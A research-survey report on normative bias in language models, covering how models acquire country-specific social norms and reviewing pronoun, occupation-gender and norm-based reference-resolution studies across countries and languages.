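# Normative bias in language models: country differences in social norms and the role of training exposure

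## What it means for a model to hold biased norms

Normative bias in a language model is a systematic tilt in the model's social norms towards those of some countries or groups. The bias can be in what the model assumes when the user names no country, or in what it has learned about the countries the user does name. People all over the world ask chatbots built on these models about manners, family life and work, and an answer that suits one country can be bad advice in another. Many studies find that models lean towards Western and especially American norms. The cause is less settled, and the remedy depends on it, since more text from neglected countries will not help much if the problem is in the test or the prompt.

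### Social norms

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about how people do and should behave in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* stresses how people should behave, describing norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden.

People can follow a practice themselves without expecting it of others, as many Americans do with taking off shoes at home. According to YouGov's *Most Americans take their shoes off at home* (2018), 31 per cent of Americans always take their shoes off at home and another 26 per cent do so most of the time, yet only 10 per cent always ask guests to do the same. In another YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 59 per cent left the choice to visitors, 24 per cent preferred shoes off and 17 per cent preferred them on. In India, by contrast, guests customarily remove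 their shoes before entering, and hosts often find it rude if they don't, according to the encyclopedia article *Removal of footwear indoors*.

A country's norm is an average over people who disagree. In a May 2023 CBS News and YouGov poll, nearly half of American adults under 30 said they would ask guests to remove their shoes, but very few people 45 and over said they would.

Surveys can measure separately how common people think an act is and how appropriate they think it is. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate it is to do things like laugh, argue or eat in places like a library, a bus or a funeral. Some of them also rated how common each act is. The two ratings had a correlation of .84 across the 150 combinations of act and setting, so acts that people thought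 were common were generally also ones they thought acceptable. The survey also found that norms vary far more between situations than between societies. Laughing at a funeral, for example, is considered inappropriate in nearly every society. A model can therefore score well on everyday norms by learning what all societies share, and still be poor at the differences between them.

### How a model picks up norms

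In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a language model, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings so that it gives higher probability to the words people actually wrote in an enormous body of text. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) illustrates the consequence with the word "nurse", which appears in English text far more often near "hospital" than near "theater", and far more often in sentences with "she" or "her" than with "he" or "him". The first pattern comes from the word's meaning and the second from who currently does the job, but the training objective treats them alike. A model can pick up social norms in the same way, often from text that never states them. For example, a story in which a guest walks in and sits down on the sofa, with no mention of shoes, suggests that guests aren't expected to take their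 shoes off.

In post-training, developers tune the pretrained model to follow instructions and match human preferences, often by having people judge its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Those people have their own norms, so this stage can add bias as well as reduce it. Resnik doubts that it can reduce harmful bias very far, because the associations are part of the model's underlying representations and can persist even when its answers improve. This is an argument from a position paper, not an experimental result.

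Some tests measure a model's expectations indirectly, and many of these use pronouns. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers can resolve with background knowledge but not with grammar alone. In the example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. They rely on expectations about how officials and protesters behave, which can differ between countries, unlike knowledge about, say, the size of suitcases.

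### Three forms of normative bias

A model's norms can be biased in different ways, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people rate an act from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate), and a model estimates those ratings.

| Prompt | People's average rating | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Country A named | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Country B named | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| No country named | none | +1.4 |

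The last row shows the model's default norms, which it applies when the prompt names no country. Its default rating of +1.4 is 0.1 from the rating in A and 1.9 from the rating in B. One act is weak evidence of bias, since any answer has to be nearer to some countries than to others. The default is biased if it is close to the same few countries over many acts. "Close to A" can mean close to what people in A say or close to the model's own estimate for A (here +1.3). The default is close to both in this example, but it could be close to only one if the model's estimate for A were wrong.

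The second form is compression, the spread of the model's estimates across countries divided by the spread among people. Researchers usually measure spread with the standard deviation. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) does so when comparing four models with the 90-society survey. With only two countries, the ratio of standard deviations equals the ratio of the differences. People in A and B differ by 2.0 points and the model's estimates differ by 0.7, so compression is 0.7/2.0 = 0.35. Any value below 1 means that the model's estimates for different countries are too similar.

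A model can also put countries in the wrong order. It orders A and B correctly here, with A above B in both columns. But if we add a country C, where people rate the act +0.5 and the model estimates +0.2, the model wrongly places C below B. The cross-cultural correlation measures this by comparing the model's estimates with the survey's averages across countries, one behaviour at a time. It falls from 1 with two countries to about 0.63 with three. Compression rises from 0.35 to about 0.56, because the mistaken estimate for C widens the model's spread. That rise looks like an improvement even though the order is now wrong, so a study that reports only one of the two numbers can mislead.

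Resnik's general definition of bias helps to connect the first two forms. Let P(o) be the probability a system gives to each output before it sees any input, and P(o|a) the probability once it has the input a. Resnik defines bias as

B = 1 / D(P(o|a) ‖ P(o)),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution lies from the second. The less an input changes the output, the larger B becomes. Treat the country's name as the input, and a compressed model is one whose answers stay near its default whichever country the prompt names. In the example, naming B moves the estimate by 0.8 points when it ought to move by 1.9. Wrong ordering escapes this formula, since a model may respond strongly to a country's name and respond in the wrong direction.

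Defaults are also hard to judge because a question that mentions no country has no correct answer to compare them with. *DiSCo* (2026) offers models several plausible responses to an ordinary lifestyle prompt, each from a different culture, and counts a model as unbiased if it picks every culture equally often. The framework rightly separates this tendency from factual knowledge about cultures, since a model may know the customs of a country it never picks. But equal shares are only one possible ideal, and one could instead weight cultures by population or want the model to ask where the user lives.

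### Two terms with other meanings

Some researchers use "normative bias" to mean distance from an ideal. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, measure how often a model's gender split for an occupation falls between 45 and 55 per cent, and separately compare the model's split with the real one in national census data. They use "normative" to refer to the distribution they consider fair. In this report, the word refers to a population's social norms, whether or not they are fair, so a model that accurately reported a country's unequal norms would show no normative bias.

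In this report, "training exposure" means how often, and in what form, a country and its norms appear in a model's training text. It differs from "exposure bias", a technical term unrelated to countries. During training, a model predicts each word from text that a person wrote, but in use it continues from its own output. An early mistake then becomes part of the context for everything after it, and errors can accumulate, as *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) describes. Engineers still use the term this way, for example in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), on training reasoning models that store their numbers at low precision.

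### Exposure, task design and elicitation

Return to country B, where people's average is −0.5 and the model's estimate is +0.6. There are three main candidates for what went wrong.

The training text may have contained too little about B, or too little about its norms, so the model's estimate relies on patterns from better-covered countries. If so, errors should be largest for the countries with the least text. They should persist when the wording or answer scale changes, since rewording a question cannot elicit what the model never learned. They should shrink when developers add suitable text about B and retrain the model.

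Much of the evidence for this account concerns things other than norms. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites an evaluation of factual and procedural cultural knowledge in which models did worst on regions that the usual training text covers thinly, including North Africa, the Middle East and parts of South America. In *WikiOriginQA* (2026), a test of facts from Wikipedia, models were more accurate when the knowledge came from an English article or had spread into English, though the paper notes that questions without an English article behind them may simply be harder. Raw counts of how often something appears in text can also fail to predict what models do. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) found that models given no hint of the user's country answer mostly in metric units, although in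 the web text searched for the study, imperial units of size are about as common as metric ones and imperial units make up about 70 per cent of mentions of speed units.

Task design is everything in a test, apart from the model's norms, that can affect the result: the wording, answer options, scale, language and choice of annotators. If task design caused the error for B, the estimate should vary when researchers reorder the options or rephrase the question, and different annotators might mark the same answer as correct. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports high instability of this kind when the same survey-style material appears in different formats. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about broad values. In 42 per cent of the usable model-question pairs, noise from the instrument exceeded the differences between models, though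 the models still clustered towards Western positions. Noise on that scale casts more doubt on fine comparisons between models than on their overall Western tilt.

Elicitation is the way a prompt draws out, or fails to draw out, what a model has learned. If elicitation is the problem, the model has learned the norms of B but does not use them until a prompt draws them out, so the right prompt should correct the estimate without new training. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", which is right for Japan, when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Across seven models and several languages, accuracy on cultural questions was usually more than 10 percentage points higher when an English prompt stated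 the user's country than when only the language of the prompt implied it. However, stories written under the explicit prompts were more alike and more stereotyped, so some of what a country's name draws out may be cliché.

Miao and colleagues found a similar gap with units of measurement. After one or two cues in a conversation, such as a local shop or a phone number, models could almost always name the user's country when asked, but they often failed to answer in that country's units. Instructing the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap in the bigger ones. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) found a related problem inside 18 open models, where a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal state) can detect a mythological figure that the model then fails to name. Unlike these two studies, *The Culture Within* (2026)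 examined norms. Across 75 countries and three open models, it found that naming the country helped most where it shifted the model's internal state furthest.

These predictions overlap. If a new prompt changes the estimate for B, the cause could be task design or elicitation. Under elicitation, the estimate should move towards the true value of −0.5, and estimates for most acts and most countries should also become more accurate, whereas a format artefact would not be expected to produce such consistent improvement. Further training is also ambiguous, because it may supply norms the model lacked or only teach it to use norms it already had, and only the first would support the exposure explanation. More than one explanation may also hold at once. For example, a model may learn a norm that is rare in the training text so weakly that only a very explicit prompt elicits it. Eriksson and colleagues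 could not tell whether the compression in their four models came from missing knowledge, poor elicitation or poor calibration, in which a model represents B's disapproval but outputs the wrong number for it.

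## Pronoun tests of norms about gender and work

Most pronoun tests of norms are about jobs. People have expectations about whether a nurse or a plumber is a man or a woman, and governments publish figures on who does each job, so researchers can compare a model's output with those figures. The figures describe only how people behave, but a social norm also includes beliefs about how people ought to behave. Someone can expect a plumber to be a man without thinking that plumbers ought to be men.

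### How a pronoun becomes a measure

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known early test of this kind, a set of sentences called Winogender schemas. In one of them, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" must be the paramedic. A partner sentence ends "even though she was already dead", so "she" must be the passenger. Each sentence also has versions with "he" and "they". The "he" and "she" versions differ only in the pronoun (a minimal pair), so if a program links "he" to the paramedic but "she" to the passenger, gender must have made the difference.

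The full set covers 60 occupations. Each has two templates, three pronouns and two ways of describing the other person ("the passenger" or "someone"), which makes 720 sentences. Ten people judged each sentence, and the majority gave the intended answer for 718 of them.

Rudinger and colleagues tested three coreference systems, programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person. A system of hand-written rules gave different answers for "he" and "she" in 68 per cent of the sentence pairs, a statistical system in 28 per cent and a neural network in 13 per cent. The researchers then scored each occupation by taking the percentage of "she" sentences in which the system linked the pronoun to the worker and subtracting the same percentage for "he". A score of 100 means that the system always linked "she" to the worker and never linked "he".

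These scores correlated with the share of women in each job according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, at 0.55 for the rule-based system and 0.31 for each of the other two. They correlated more strongly with how often web news refers to people in the job as women (0.87, 0.46 and 0.35). For example, women made up 38.5 per cent of American managers but only about 5 per cent of the managers mentioned in the news text, and the systems never treated a manager as a woman. Part of the fit with the news text was built in because the systems had direct access to those same text counts, so it is weaker evidence for training exposure than it appears.

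Rudinger and colleagues caution that the test can reveal a bias but cannot prove that a system has none. It also cannot measure differences between countries, since it uses one language and one country's figures. Newer tests often still use American figures. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) sorted 40 occupations by US labour statistics and found that 22 language models still mostly use pronouns in line with stereotypes. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares stories written by versions of one open model with US figures for 15 occupations. A test with only American figures cannot show whether a model matches them because it has learned American patterns in particular or because the same patterns hold in many countries.

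### Resolving a pronoun and predicting one

Winogender tests pronoun resolution, in which a system must identify the person a pronoun refers to. Other tests leave the pronoun blank, as in "The engineer said that ___ was late", and compare the probabilities that a model assigns to "he" and "she". These tests suit language models well because the models are trained to predict words.

A model can get a resolution question wrong because it can't follow the sentence, rather than because of bias. *WinoPron* (2024) tries to separate the two causes, and also criticises the original Winogender analysis for treating forms such as "he", "him" and "his" as equivalent. In prediction, there is usually no wrong answer. An engineer can be a "he" or a "she", so a preference for "he" reveals an expectation but isn't a mistake. The preference may not be specific to engineers, since a model can favour "he" for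 every job.

In some languages, a model that relies on expectations about gender and work can make a grammatical mistake. *Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias* (González, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) tests for this in Danish, Swedish, Russian and Chinese. In English, if a surgeon puts a book on "his" table, the table may belong to the surgeon or to another man. Danish has a separate, genderless word for the surgeon's own table, so the Danish words for "his" and "her" can only refer to someone else. A model that takes "his table" to be the surgeon's has followed the expectation that surgeons are men and broken this rule.

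The researchers generated sentences for 60 occupations and used them in four tasks, including resolution and prediction. They had resolution systems only for Russian and Chinese. They found gender bias in every combination of task and language they tested. They also compared the errors with labour statistics from the US and from the countries where the languages are spoken. The errors often correlated more strongly with the statistics from those countries than with the US ones, though this varied by task and language. This is a first hint that models pick up something specific to a country.

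### The census study

Touileb and colleagues, who call an even gender split "normative", looked for such a fit directly. They took official gender figures for 235 occupations in France, 2,415 in Norway, 3,325 in the UK and 314 in the US. They combined the occupations with 28 gendered identifiers in each language, such as "she", "the brothers" and "the aunt", and with six predicates (phrases that say someone has a job). This gave about 12,700 to 69,700 test sentences per country.

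The study covered ten masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. Four were trained on Norwegian, four on English and two on French. The researchers hid the identifier in each sentence and recorded the probability that the model gave it. They combined the probabilities in two steps:

proba_G = Σ_i T_p / |i|

score_O = Σ T_O / |T_O|

In the first formula, T_p is the probability of identifier i in a template with predicate p, and |i| is the number of identifiers, so proba_G is the average probability of one gender's identifiers. The second formula averages these values over all templates T_O for occupation O. Comparing the female and male results gives the model's gender split for that occupation, such as 70 per cent female.

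Two scores then summarise the splits. The normative score is the percentage of occupations for which the model's split is roughly even. The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that the model puts in the same group as the census: female-dominated (more than 55 per cent women), male-dominated (more than 55 per cent men) or balanced. Both are called bias scores, but a higher number means a closer match to an even split or to the census, respectively.

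Normative scores ran from 0 to 18.55, so the models rarely gave an even split. Descriptive scores were higher, between 34.10 and 48.88, and the researchers concluded that most of the models reflect the real distribution to some extent. A second table, which breaks the descriptive score down by type of job, gives reason to doubt this. The table below combines the two tables for some of the models. Its last three columns add up to the descriptive score, apart from rounding.

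| Model and census data | Normative score | Descriptive score | From female-dominated jobs | From male-dominated jobs | From balanced jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT, Norway | 16.23 | 39.31 | 22.34 | 15.50 | 1.46 |
| NB-BERT Large, Norway | 11.35 | 40.90 | 33.82 | 6.95 | 0.12 |
| BERT Large, UK | 13.73 | 40.43 | 31.63 | 7.56 | 1.23 |
| RoBERTa Large, UK | 0.00 | 34.56 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
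| BERT base, US | 17.25 | 43.29 | 39.93 | 0.95 | 2.39 |
| BERT Large, US | 12.46 | 48.88 | 40.09 | 7.02 | 1.75 |
| RoBERTa Large, US | 0.31 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CamemBERT, France | 10.46 | 34.10 | 0.00 | 34.10 | 0.00 |
| BARThez, France | 6.45 | 37.08 | 0.00 | 37.08 | 0.00 |

RoBERTa Large scores 34.56 on the British data. Its answers matched the data only for female-dominated jobs, and it never gave an even split. The simplest explanation is that it favoured women for every occupation on the list. If so, 34.56 is the percentage of occupations on the British list that women dominate, and a program that always printed "female" would get the same score. The smaller version of RoBERTa also scores 34.56, as one would expect if both models favoured women every time.

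By the same reasoning, the baseline for the other English models on the American data is about 42.81, the score for always answering "female". BERT base scores half a point above that and BERT Large six points above, so only the larger model shows much sign of having learned which jobs are mostly done by women and which by men. The French models have the opposite pattern and score nothing on female-dominated jobs. This could reflect their training text, but it could also reflect French grammar, because many French job titles, unlike English ones, have masculine and feminine forms that reveal the gender of the hidden word.

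Touileb and colleagues warn against comparing scores across countries, because each country's list contains different occupations. RoBERTa, for example, scores eight points higher on the American data than on the British, but if it gives the same answer for every job, the whole gap comes from the lists rather than from better knowledge of American working life. The researchers also note that English and French are spoken in many countries, so a model trained on English text isn't specific to the UK or the US.

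Norwegian is easier to tie to one country. *Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2022) compared four Norwegian models and two multilingual ones with Norway's figures for 418 occupations. It used macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts female and male jobs equally and has a maximum of 1. On sentences of the form "she is a [job]", the Norwegian models scored between 0.69 and 0.75, and the multilingual ones scored 0.52 and 0.65.

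The exposure account predicts this, since the Norwegian models were trained only on Norwegian text. But their clearest successes were on jobs that one gender dominates, such as midwife and bricklayer. Women also dominate midwifery in the French and British figures, so a model can get that job right without information specific to Norway. On jobs that men and women in Norway share about equally, such as doctor and judge, all six models did badly and mostly leaned male.

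The result also depended on the wording. Changing "is a" to "works as a", which hardly alters the meaning, lowered one Norwegian model's result from 0.73 to 0.54 and raised another's from 0.75 to 0.82. Adding sentences before the test sentence can also shift pronoun choices.

### Chatbots and ambiguous sentences

Chatbots can answer questions about a sentence, so researchers no longer need to read probabilities. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models sentences in which the pronoun could refer to either of two people. In one, a doctor phones a nurse "because she was late for the morning shift", and the model has to say who was late. They made four versions of each sentence by swapping the jobs and the pronouns. This lets them distinguish a model that matches pronouns to stereotypes from one that always picks the subject or always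 picks the less powerful person.

On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". They pointed out that the pronoun was ambiguous only 5 per cent of the time, although three of the four usually acknowledged this when asked whether it could refer to the other person. When the sentence named the people, as in "Mary, the doctor" and "John, the nurse", the models followed the names rather than the stereotype at least 97 per cent of the time.

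Kotek and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices followed actual employment or people's beliefs about it. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, to compare the choices with US employment figures and with English speakers' ratings of how male or female each job seems. For "he", tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the employment figures. For "she", the two values were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. The researchers had picked the jobs using such ratings, which may have favored the ratings in this comparison. Still, beliefs are closer to norms than employment figures are, and a model that learns from text is exposed more to what people write about jobs than to who holds them.

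While these tests concern who does a job, Leonardelli, Casula and colleagues (2026), in *Real Men are Tough*, studied beliefs about how men ought to behave. They had five open models rate the 49 statements in the Male Role Norms Inventory, a psychological questionnaire, on a seven-point scale. One statement was "when the going gets tough, men should get tough". Most of the ratings were neutral or below, and those from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters (adjustable internal values), were consistently below neutral.

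For the indirect test, the researchers wrote 147 short scenarios, three for each statement. In one, two people face a difficult situation. One talks about pushing through without complaint and the other about slowing down to recover, but the text doesn't say which is which. The model has to say who is more likely to believe the statement about toughness, or answer that there isn't enough information, which is correct. The researchers scored the answers with

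diff-bias = n₁/N₁ − n₂/N₂.

In the ambiguous scenarios, this is the share of answers that pick the man minus the share that pick the woman.

The models almost never answered that they lacked information. When the two people were labelled Person A and Person B, the models' guesses were balanced. When they were labelled a man and a woman, the guesses strongly favoured the man. The guesses also favoured the man, though less strongly, in control scenarios where nobody did anything related to the norm. This tendency was strongest for statements about toughness and being handy with repairs. Larger models rejected the norms more firmly when asked directly, but favoured the man more in the ambiguous scenarios.

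Models that reject a norm in the questionnaire still connect it with men when they have to guess. This contrast is weaker than it seems because the two tests measure different things. In the questionnaire, each model rated how similar the statement was to its "nature as an AI language model", and a model can give a low rating without having any view on how men should behave. The researchers also counted refusals as the strongest possible disagreement, and the largest model refused 14 of the 49 items. In the scenarios, the models had to guess who believes the norm, and a model could expect men to hold traditional views about men without applying those views itself.

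The study found the same pattern in Italian, so the effect isn't confined to English. However, the Italian test used translated scenarios and the same questionnaire, which psychologists developed mainly in the US and other Western countries. The comparison also included no survey of Italians or Americans, so it can't show whether the models' expectations fit Italian norms better or worse than American ones.

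### Comparisons between countries

The most direct recent comparison of countries covers roles rather than pronouns. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the US about 12 occupations and 10 household activities. Respondents rated who most often does each one in their country, from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). The question was deliberately about what people do, not what they should do.

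Respondents in the four countries agreed about many roles. In all four, they saw caring for the elderly as a woman's role and engineering as a man's. But they saw secretaries as mostly women in the US and mostly men in India, and hairdressers as mostly women everywhere except India, where the rating was close to neutral. The roles that differ between countries are the useful ones for studying normative bias, because a model can't get them right by giving the same answer for every country.

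Official statistics may be a poor benchmark for such differences. The American answers had a correlation of 0.95 with US labour statistics, but for India the correlation was only 0.42. The Indian correlation was 0.89 for five formal jobs such as doctor and teacher, and close to zero for informal work such as subsistence farming, where official surveys often miss women. A model could therefore score worse on a census comparison like that of Touileb and colleagues because it agrees with what Indians see around them.

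When asked directly who does each role in a named country, five general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, matched the survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81. This correlation is calculated across roles within one country, unlike the cross-cultural correlation defined earlier. Since the countries agree on many roles, a model can score well and still miss some of the differences between them. The American sample had only 30 people, and the researchers recruited respondents through Facebook, which favours younger, urban and educated people.

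Kazemi and colleagues then asked eight models to write scripts and other media about a person in each role, without mentioning gender, and recorded whether the main character was a man or a woman. Compared with the direct answers, the results shifted towards men by 0.72 points on the four-point range. Cooks, for example, were male in 16 per cent of the direct answers and 79 per cent of the media. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, the shift was small and not statistically significant in English. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but absent in Hausa.

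The direct answers show that the models had learned much of the local pattern, so a simple lack of knowledge can't explain the shift. That points to elicitation, but the kind of text the models were trained on may also play a part. Studies of film and television find about three male characters for every female one, and a model asked for a script may reproduce that imbalance. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, fits this idea. It was the only model to shift towards women, and its developers had tuned it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. A Nigerian model built on the same base shifted towards men, but the two differ in language and country as well as training text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

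The prompts in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) vary both a person's country and pronoun. Each requests job suggestions for a friend who has just been laid off and may have to return to one of 25 countries. Some models often suggested low-status, stereotypically female jobs for women from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco, and high-status ones for men from Western countries. Models tuned to follow instructions were the least biased. However, the study measures bias as distance from equal shares, so it can reveal stereotypes about Moroccan women, for example, but not whether a model can correctly describe what Moroccans expect of men and women at work.

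Many studies vary only the language, which is a weak substitute for varying the country. *EuroGEST* (2025) found broadly the same gender stereotypes across the official languages of the EU, with a few exceptions. For example, models linked weakness firmly with women in Slovenian but not in most other languages. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used languages that are each spoken mainly in one country. Across 15 of them, it found no correlation between the gender gap in a model's persuasive writing and the country's score on the UN's Gender Inequality Index. This could be because models apply the same gender norms in every language, or because the index measures outcomes such as health and employment, which may not closely reflect people's norms.

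*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models in German, where the article and noun usually show a person's gender. The models had to reuse the right pronoun for someone already introduced, sometimes after sentences about another person. They were about equally accurate for men and women, whereas an earlier English version of the test had found a gap. Stereotypes about jobs were weak, and job rankings by stereotype hardly correlated between grammatical cases. Because a German sentence marks the person's gender several times, a model can rely less on expectations about gender. A lower bias score in German than in English is therefore no evidence that German text carries more equal norms, or that a model reflects Germany's norms better than America's.

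## Reference tests that depend on everyday norms

People also use norms to understand references that have nothing to do with gender. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, give the example of a shared kitchen with one clean mug and two with coffee still in them. Someone who asks for "a mug" almost certainly wants the clean one, because people don't normally drink from dirty mugs. But if they are clearing up after an event, they may well mean the dirty ones. The researchers call this norm-based reference resolution. It covers phrases like "the mug" as well as pronouns like "it".

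These tests are closer to social norms than the pronoun tests about jobs, because they concern how people ought to behave as well as what they do. They could also reveal differences between countries, since listeners from countries with different norms might pick different objects.

### The shoe and the spoon

Abrams and Scheutz (2022), in *Social Norms Guide Reference Resolution*, tested whether people use norms to work out what a speaker is referring to. They wrote four pairs of short scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same objects or seats, but the settings differ. In one scene, a shoe and a spoon are on a dining table just before dinner. Someone says "remove it", and another person takes away the shoe. In the matching scene, the shoe and spoon are on a worktable in a leather shop, and an employee takes away the spoon. Fifty native English speakers living in the United States judged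 whether the person in each scene had made the right choice and gave a reason.

In every scene, most participants agreed with the choice. All 50 accepted the back seat of a taxi, 48 accepted the shoe and 41 the spoon. Agreement was lowest, at 36, for a bookshop scene in which someone picks up a magazine rather than a toothbrush. The most common reason participants gave for each scene was that the choice was typical for the setting.

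The yes-or-no question probably raised agreement, because participants only had to find the choice acceptable and might have accepted the other object too. Abrams and Scheutz used it because pilot participants often named the object they would choose themselves rather than the one the person in the scene would choose. A test that compares countries would have the same problem if respondents answered for themselves instead of for the country in the scene.

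Abrams and Scheutz's participants all lived in the US, so their agreement is evidence only of American norms. They were unanimous about the taxi scene, but people elsewhere might answer differently. According to Study Australia's *Driving and transport safety*, a government guide, passengers in Australia normally sit in the front of a taxi, although the guide recommends the back for safety.

The researchers tested five language models, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, on the four scenes with movable objects, presenting each scene twice with the objects in a different order. The models chose the right object in only 6 of 40 attempts. One version of GPT-3 correctly chose the toothbrush in a bathroom scene both times, but it also chose the toothbrush in the bookshop, so it may just have been biased towards that word.

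### The SNIC test

The same group, Abrams and colleagues, later built a much larger test called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). In each of its 120 scenes, a robot can see five to seven objects and a person gives it an ambiguous instruction, such as "hand me the spatula". The scenes cover seven norms, such as serving food with clean items and not clearing away things that someone is using. They also cover two conflicts between norms, such as whether to deal with a hazard or a dirty item first.

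The researchers recruited 210 participants online. Each participant judged six scenes and could choose more than one object. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected got the most votes or tied for first. A program then generated 9,000 variants of these scenes, 1,000 for each norm or conflict, by changing details such as the type of object. Nobody checked the variants with human participants.

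The group tested 12 models in three conditions. The models received the description alone, the description with a version in formal logic that lists each object and its properties, or both of these with a list of the norms. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Description only | With formal version | With formal version and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
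| Llama-3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 45.0 | 43.6 | 70.5 |

The formal version made little difference on average, but the list of norms helped a lot. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack strong knowledge of unstated norms, perhaps because people rarely write them down, which would limit the models' exposure to them in training.

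However, the list contained the rules the researchers had used to decide the correct answers, so a model could do well by following it, whether or not it had already learned the norms. GPT-4.1 had probably learned that people cook with clean tools, but either did not apply this or did not identify which of several reasonable considerations determined the correct answer. The first would be a problem of elicitation and the second of task design, and the human answers give some reason to suspect task design.

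### How far people agreed with the answers

Even in the 51 scenes that the researchers kept, participants often disagreed with the expected answer. Across the nine categories, they chose only the expected object in 230 of 460 responses (50 per cent), chose it along with others in 34 per cent, and left it out in 16 per cent. The share who chose only the expected object ranged from 31.1 per cent to 64.7 per cent by category. In the 69 scenes that the researchers dropped, the expected object was not the top choice.

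GPT-4.1's score of 57 per cent therefore isn't clearly worse than a typical person's. The comparison is rough because people could choose several objects and judged the original scenes rather than the variants. On the 51 original scenes, 11 of the models scored between 39 and 69 per cent.

Abrams and colleagues also report kappa, a measure of how much people agree beyond what chance would produce:

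κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of people, and P_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often people gave each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this study, it measures agreement on whether to include the expected object. Kappa was 0.215 for serving with clean items and 0.166 for cleaning dirty ones, but ranged from −0.113 to 0.073 for the other seven categories.

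These kappa values make the disagreement look worse than it was. For the norm against clearing away items in use, 15 of 17 responses included the expected object. With so many people giving the same answer, two people would agree about 79 per cent of the time by chance. The published kappa of −0.112 corresponds to actual agreement of about 77 per cent, which is high but slightly below chance. A better reason to doubt the labels is that only half the responses picked the expected object alone. Some categories also rest on very little human evidence. Two had only two scenes each, so 2,000 of the 9,000 variants come from four scenes.

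The researchers reported the participants' ages and gender balance but not where they lived, and did not compare answers by country. Some of the disagreement could reflect different national norms, or people in the same country may have read the scenes differently. Either way, SNIC has one set of correct answers for everyone, so it can't show whether a model knows one country's norms better than another's.

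### Thai and Estonian Winograd schemas

Translating a test does not necessarily remove this problem. For *Thai Winograd Schemas* (Artkaew, 2024), professional translators translated 285 Winograd schemas into Thai. They replaced the names Paul and George with Mana and Piti, and changed pronouns and idioms that would sound odd in Thai. For example, English speakers can use "they" for both readers and books, but Thai speakers don't normally use the same pronoun for people and objects. But the translators kept the meaning of each schema, including Winograd's example about councilmen and demonstrators. The Thai test therefore depends on Thai readers having the same expectations about officials and protesters as American readers.

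OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 94 per cent in English and 76 per cent in Thai, while people scored about 92 per cent in English and 88 per cent in Thai. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since. Artkaew also tested a more literal translation, and each model scored within five percentage points of its result on the adapted one. GPT-4 scored slightly higher, 80 per cent, on the literal version. The drop from English therefore seems to come more from the Thai language than from the names and idioms, and it is weak evidence about Thai norms.

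In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) adapted a test in which the model fills a blank with one of two nouns. They translated 1,767 items into Estonian, gave the people Estonian names, and corrected 89 items that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer. In 53 items they also replaced details such as places, foods and brands with Estonian ones. One of these items, in English, says that Samantha lives in the city and Patricia lives in the desert, and asks who often sees a cactus in the yard. The Estonian version contrasts the mainland with an island and replaces the cactus with a juniper. Answering it takes local knowledge of plants rather than norms.

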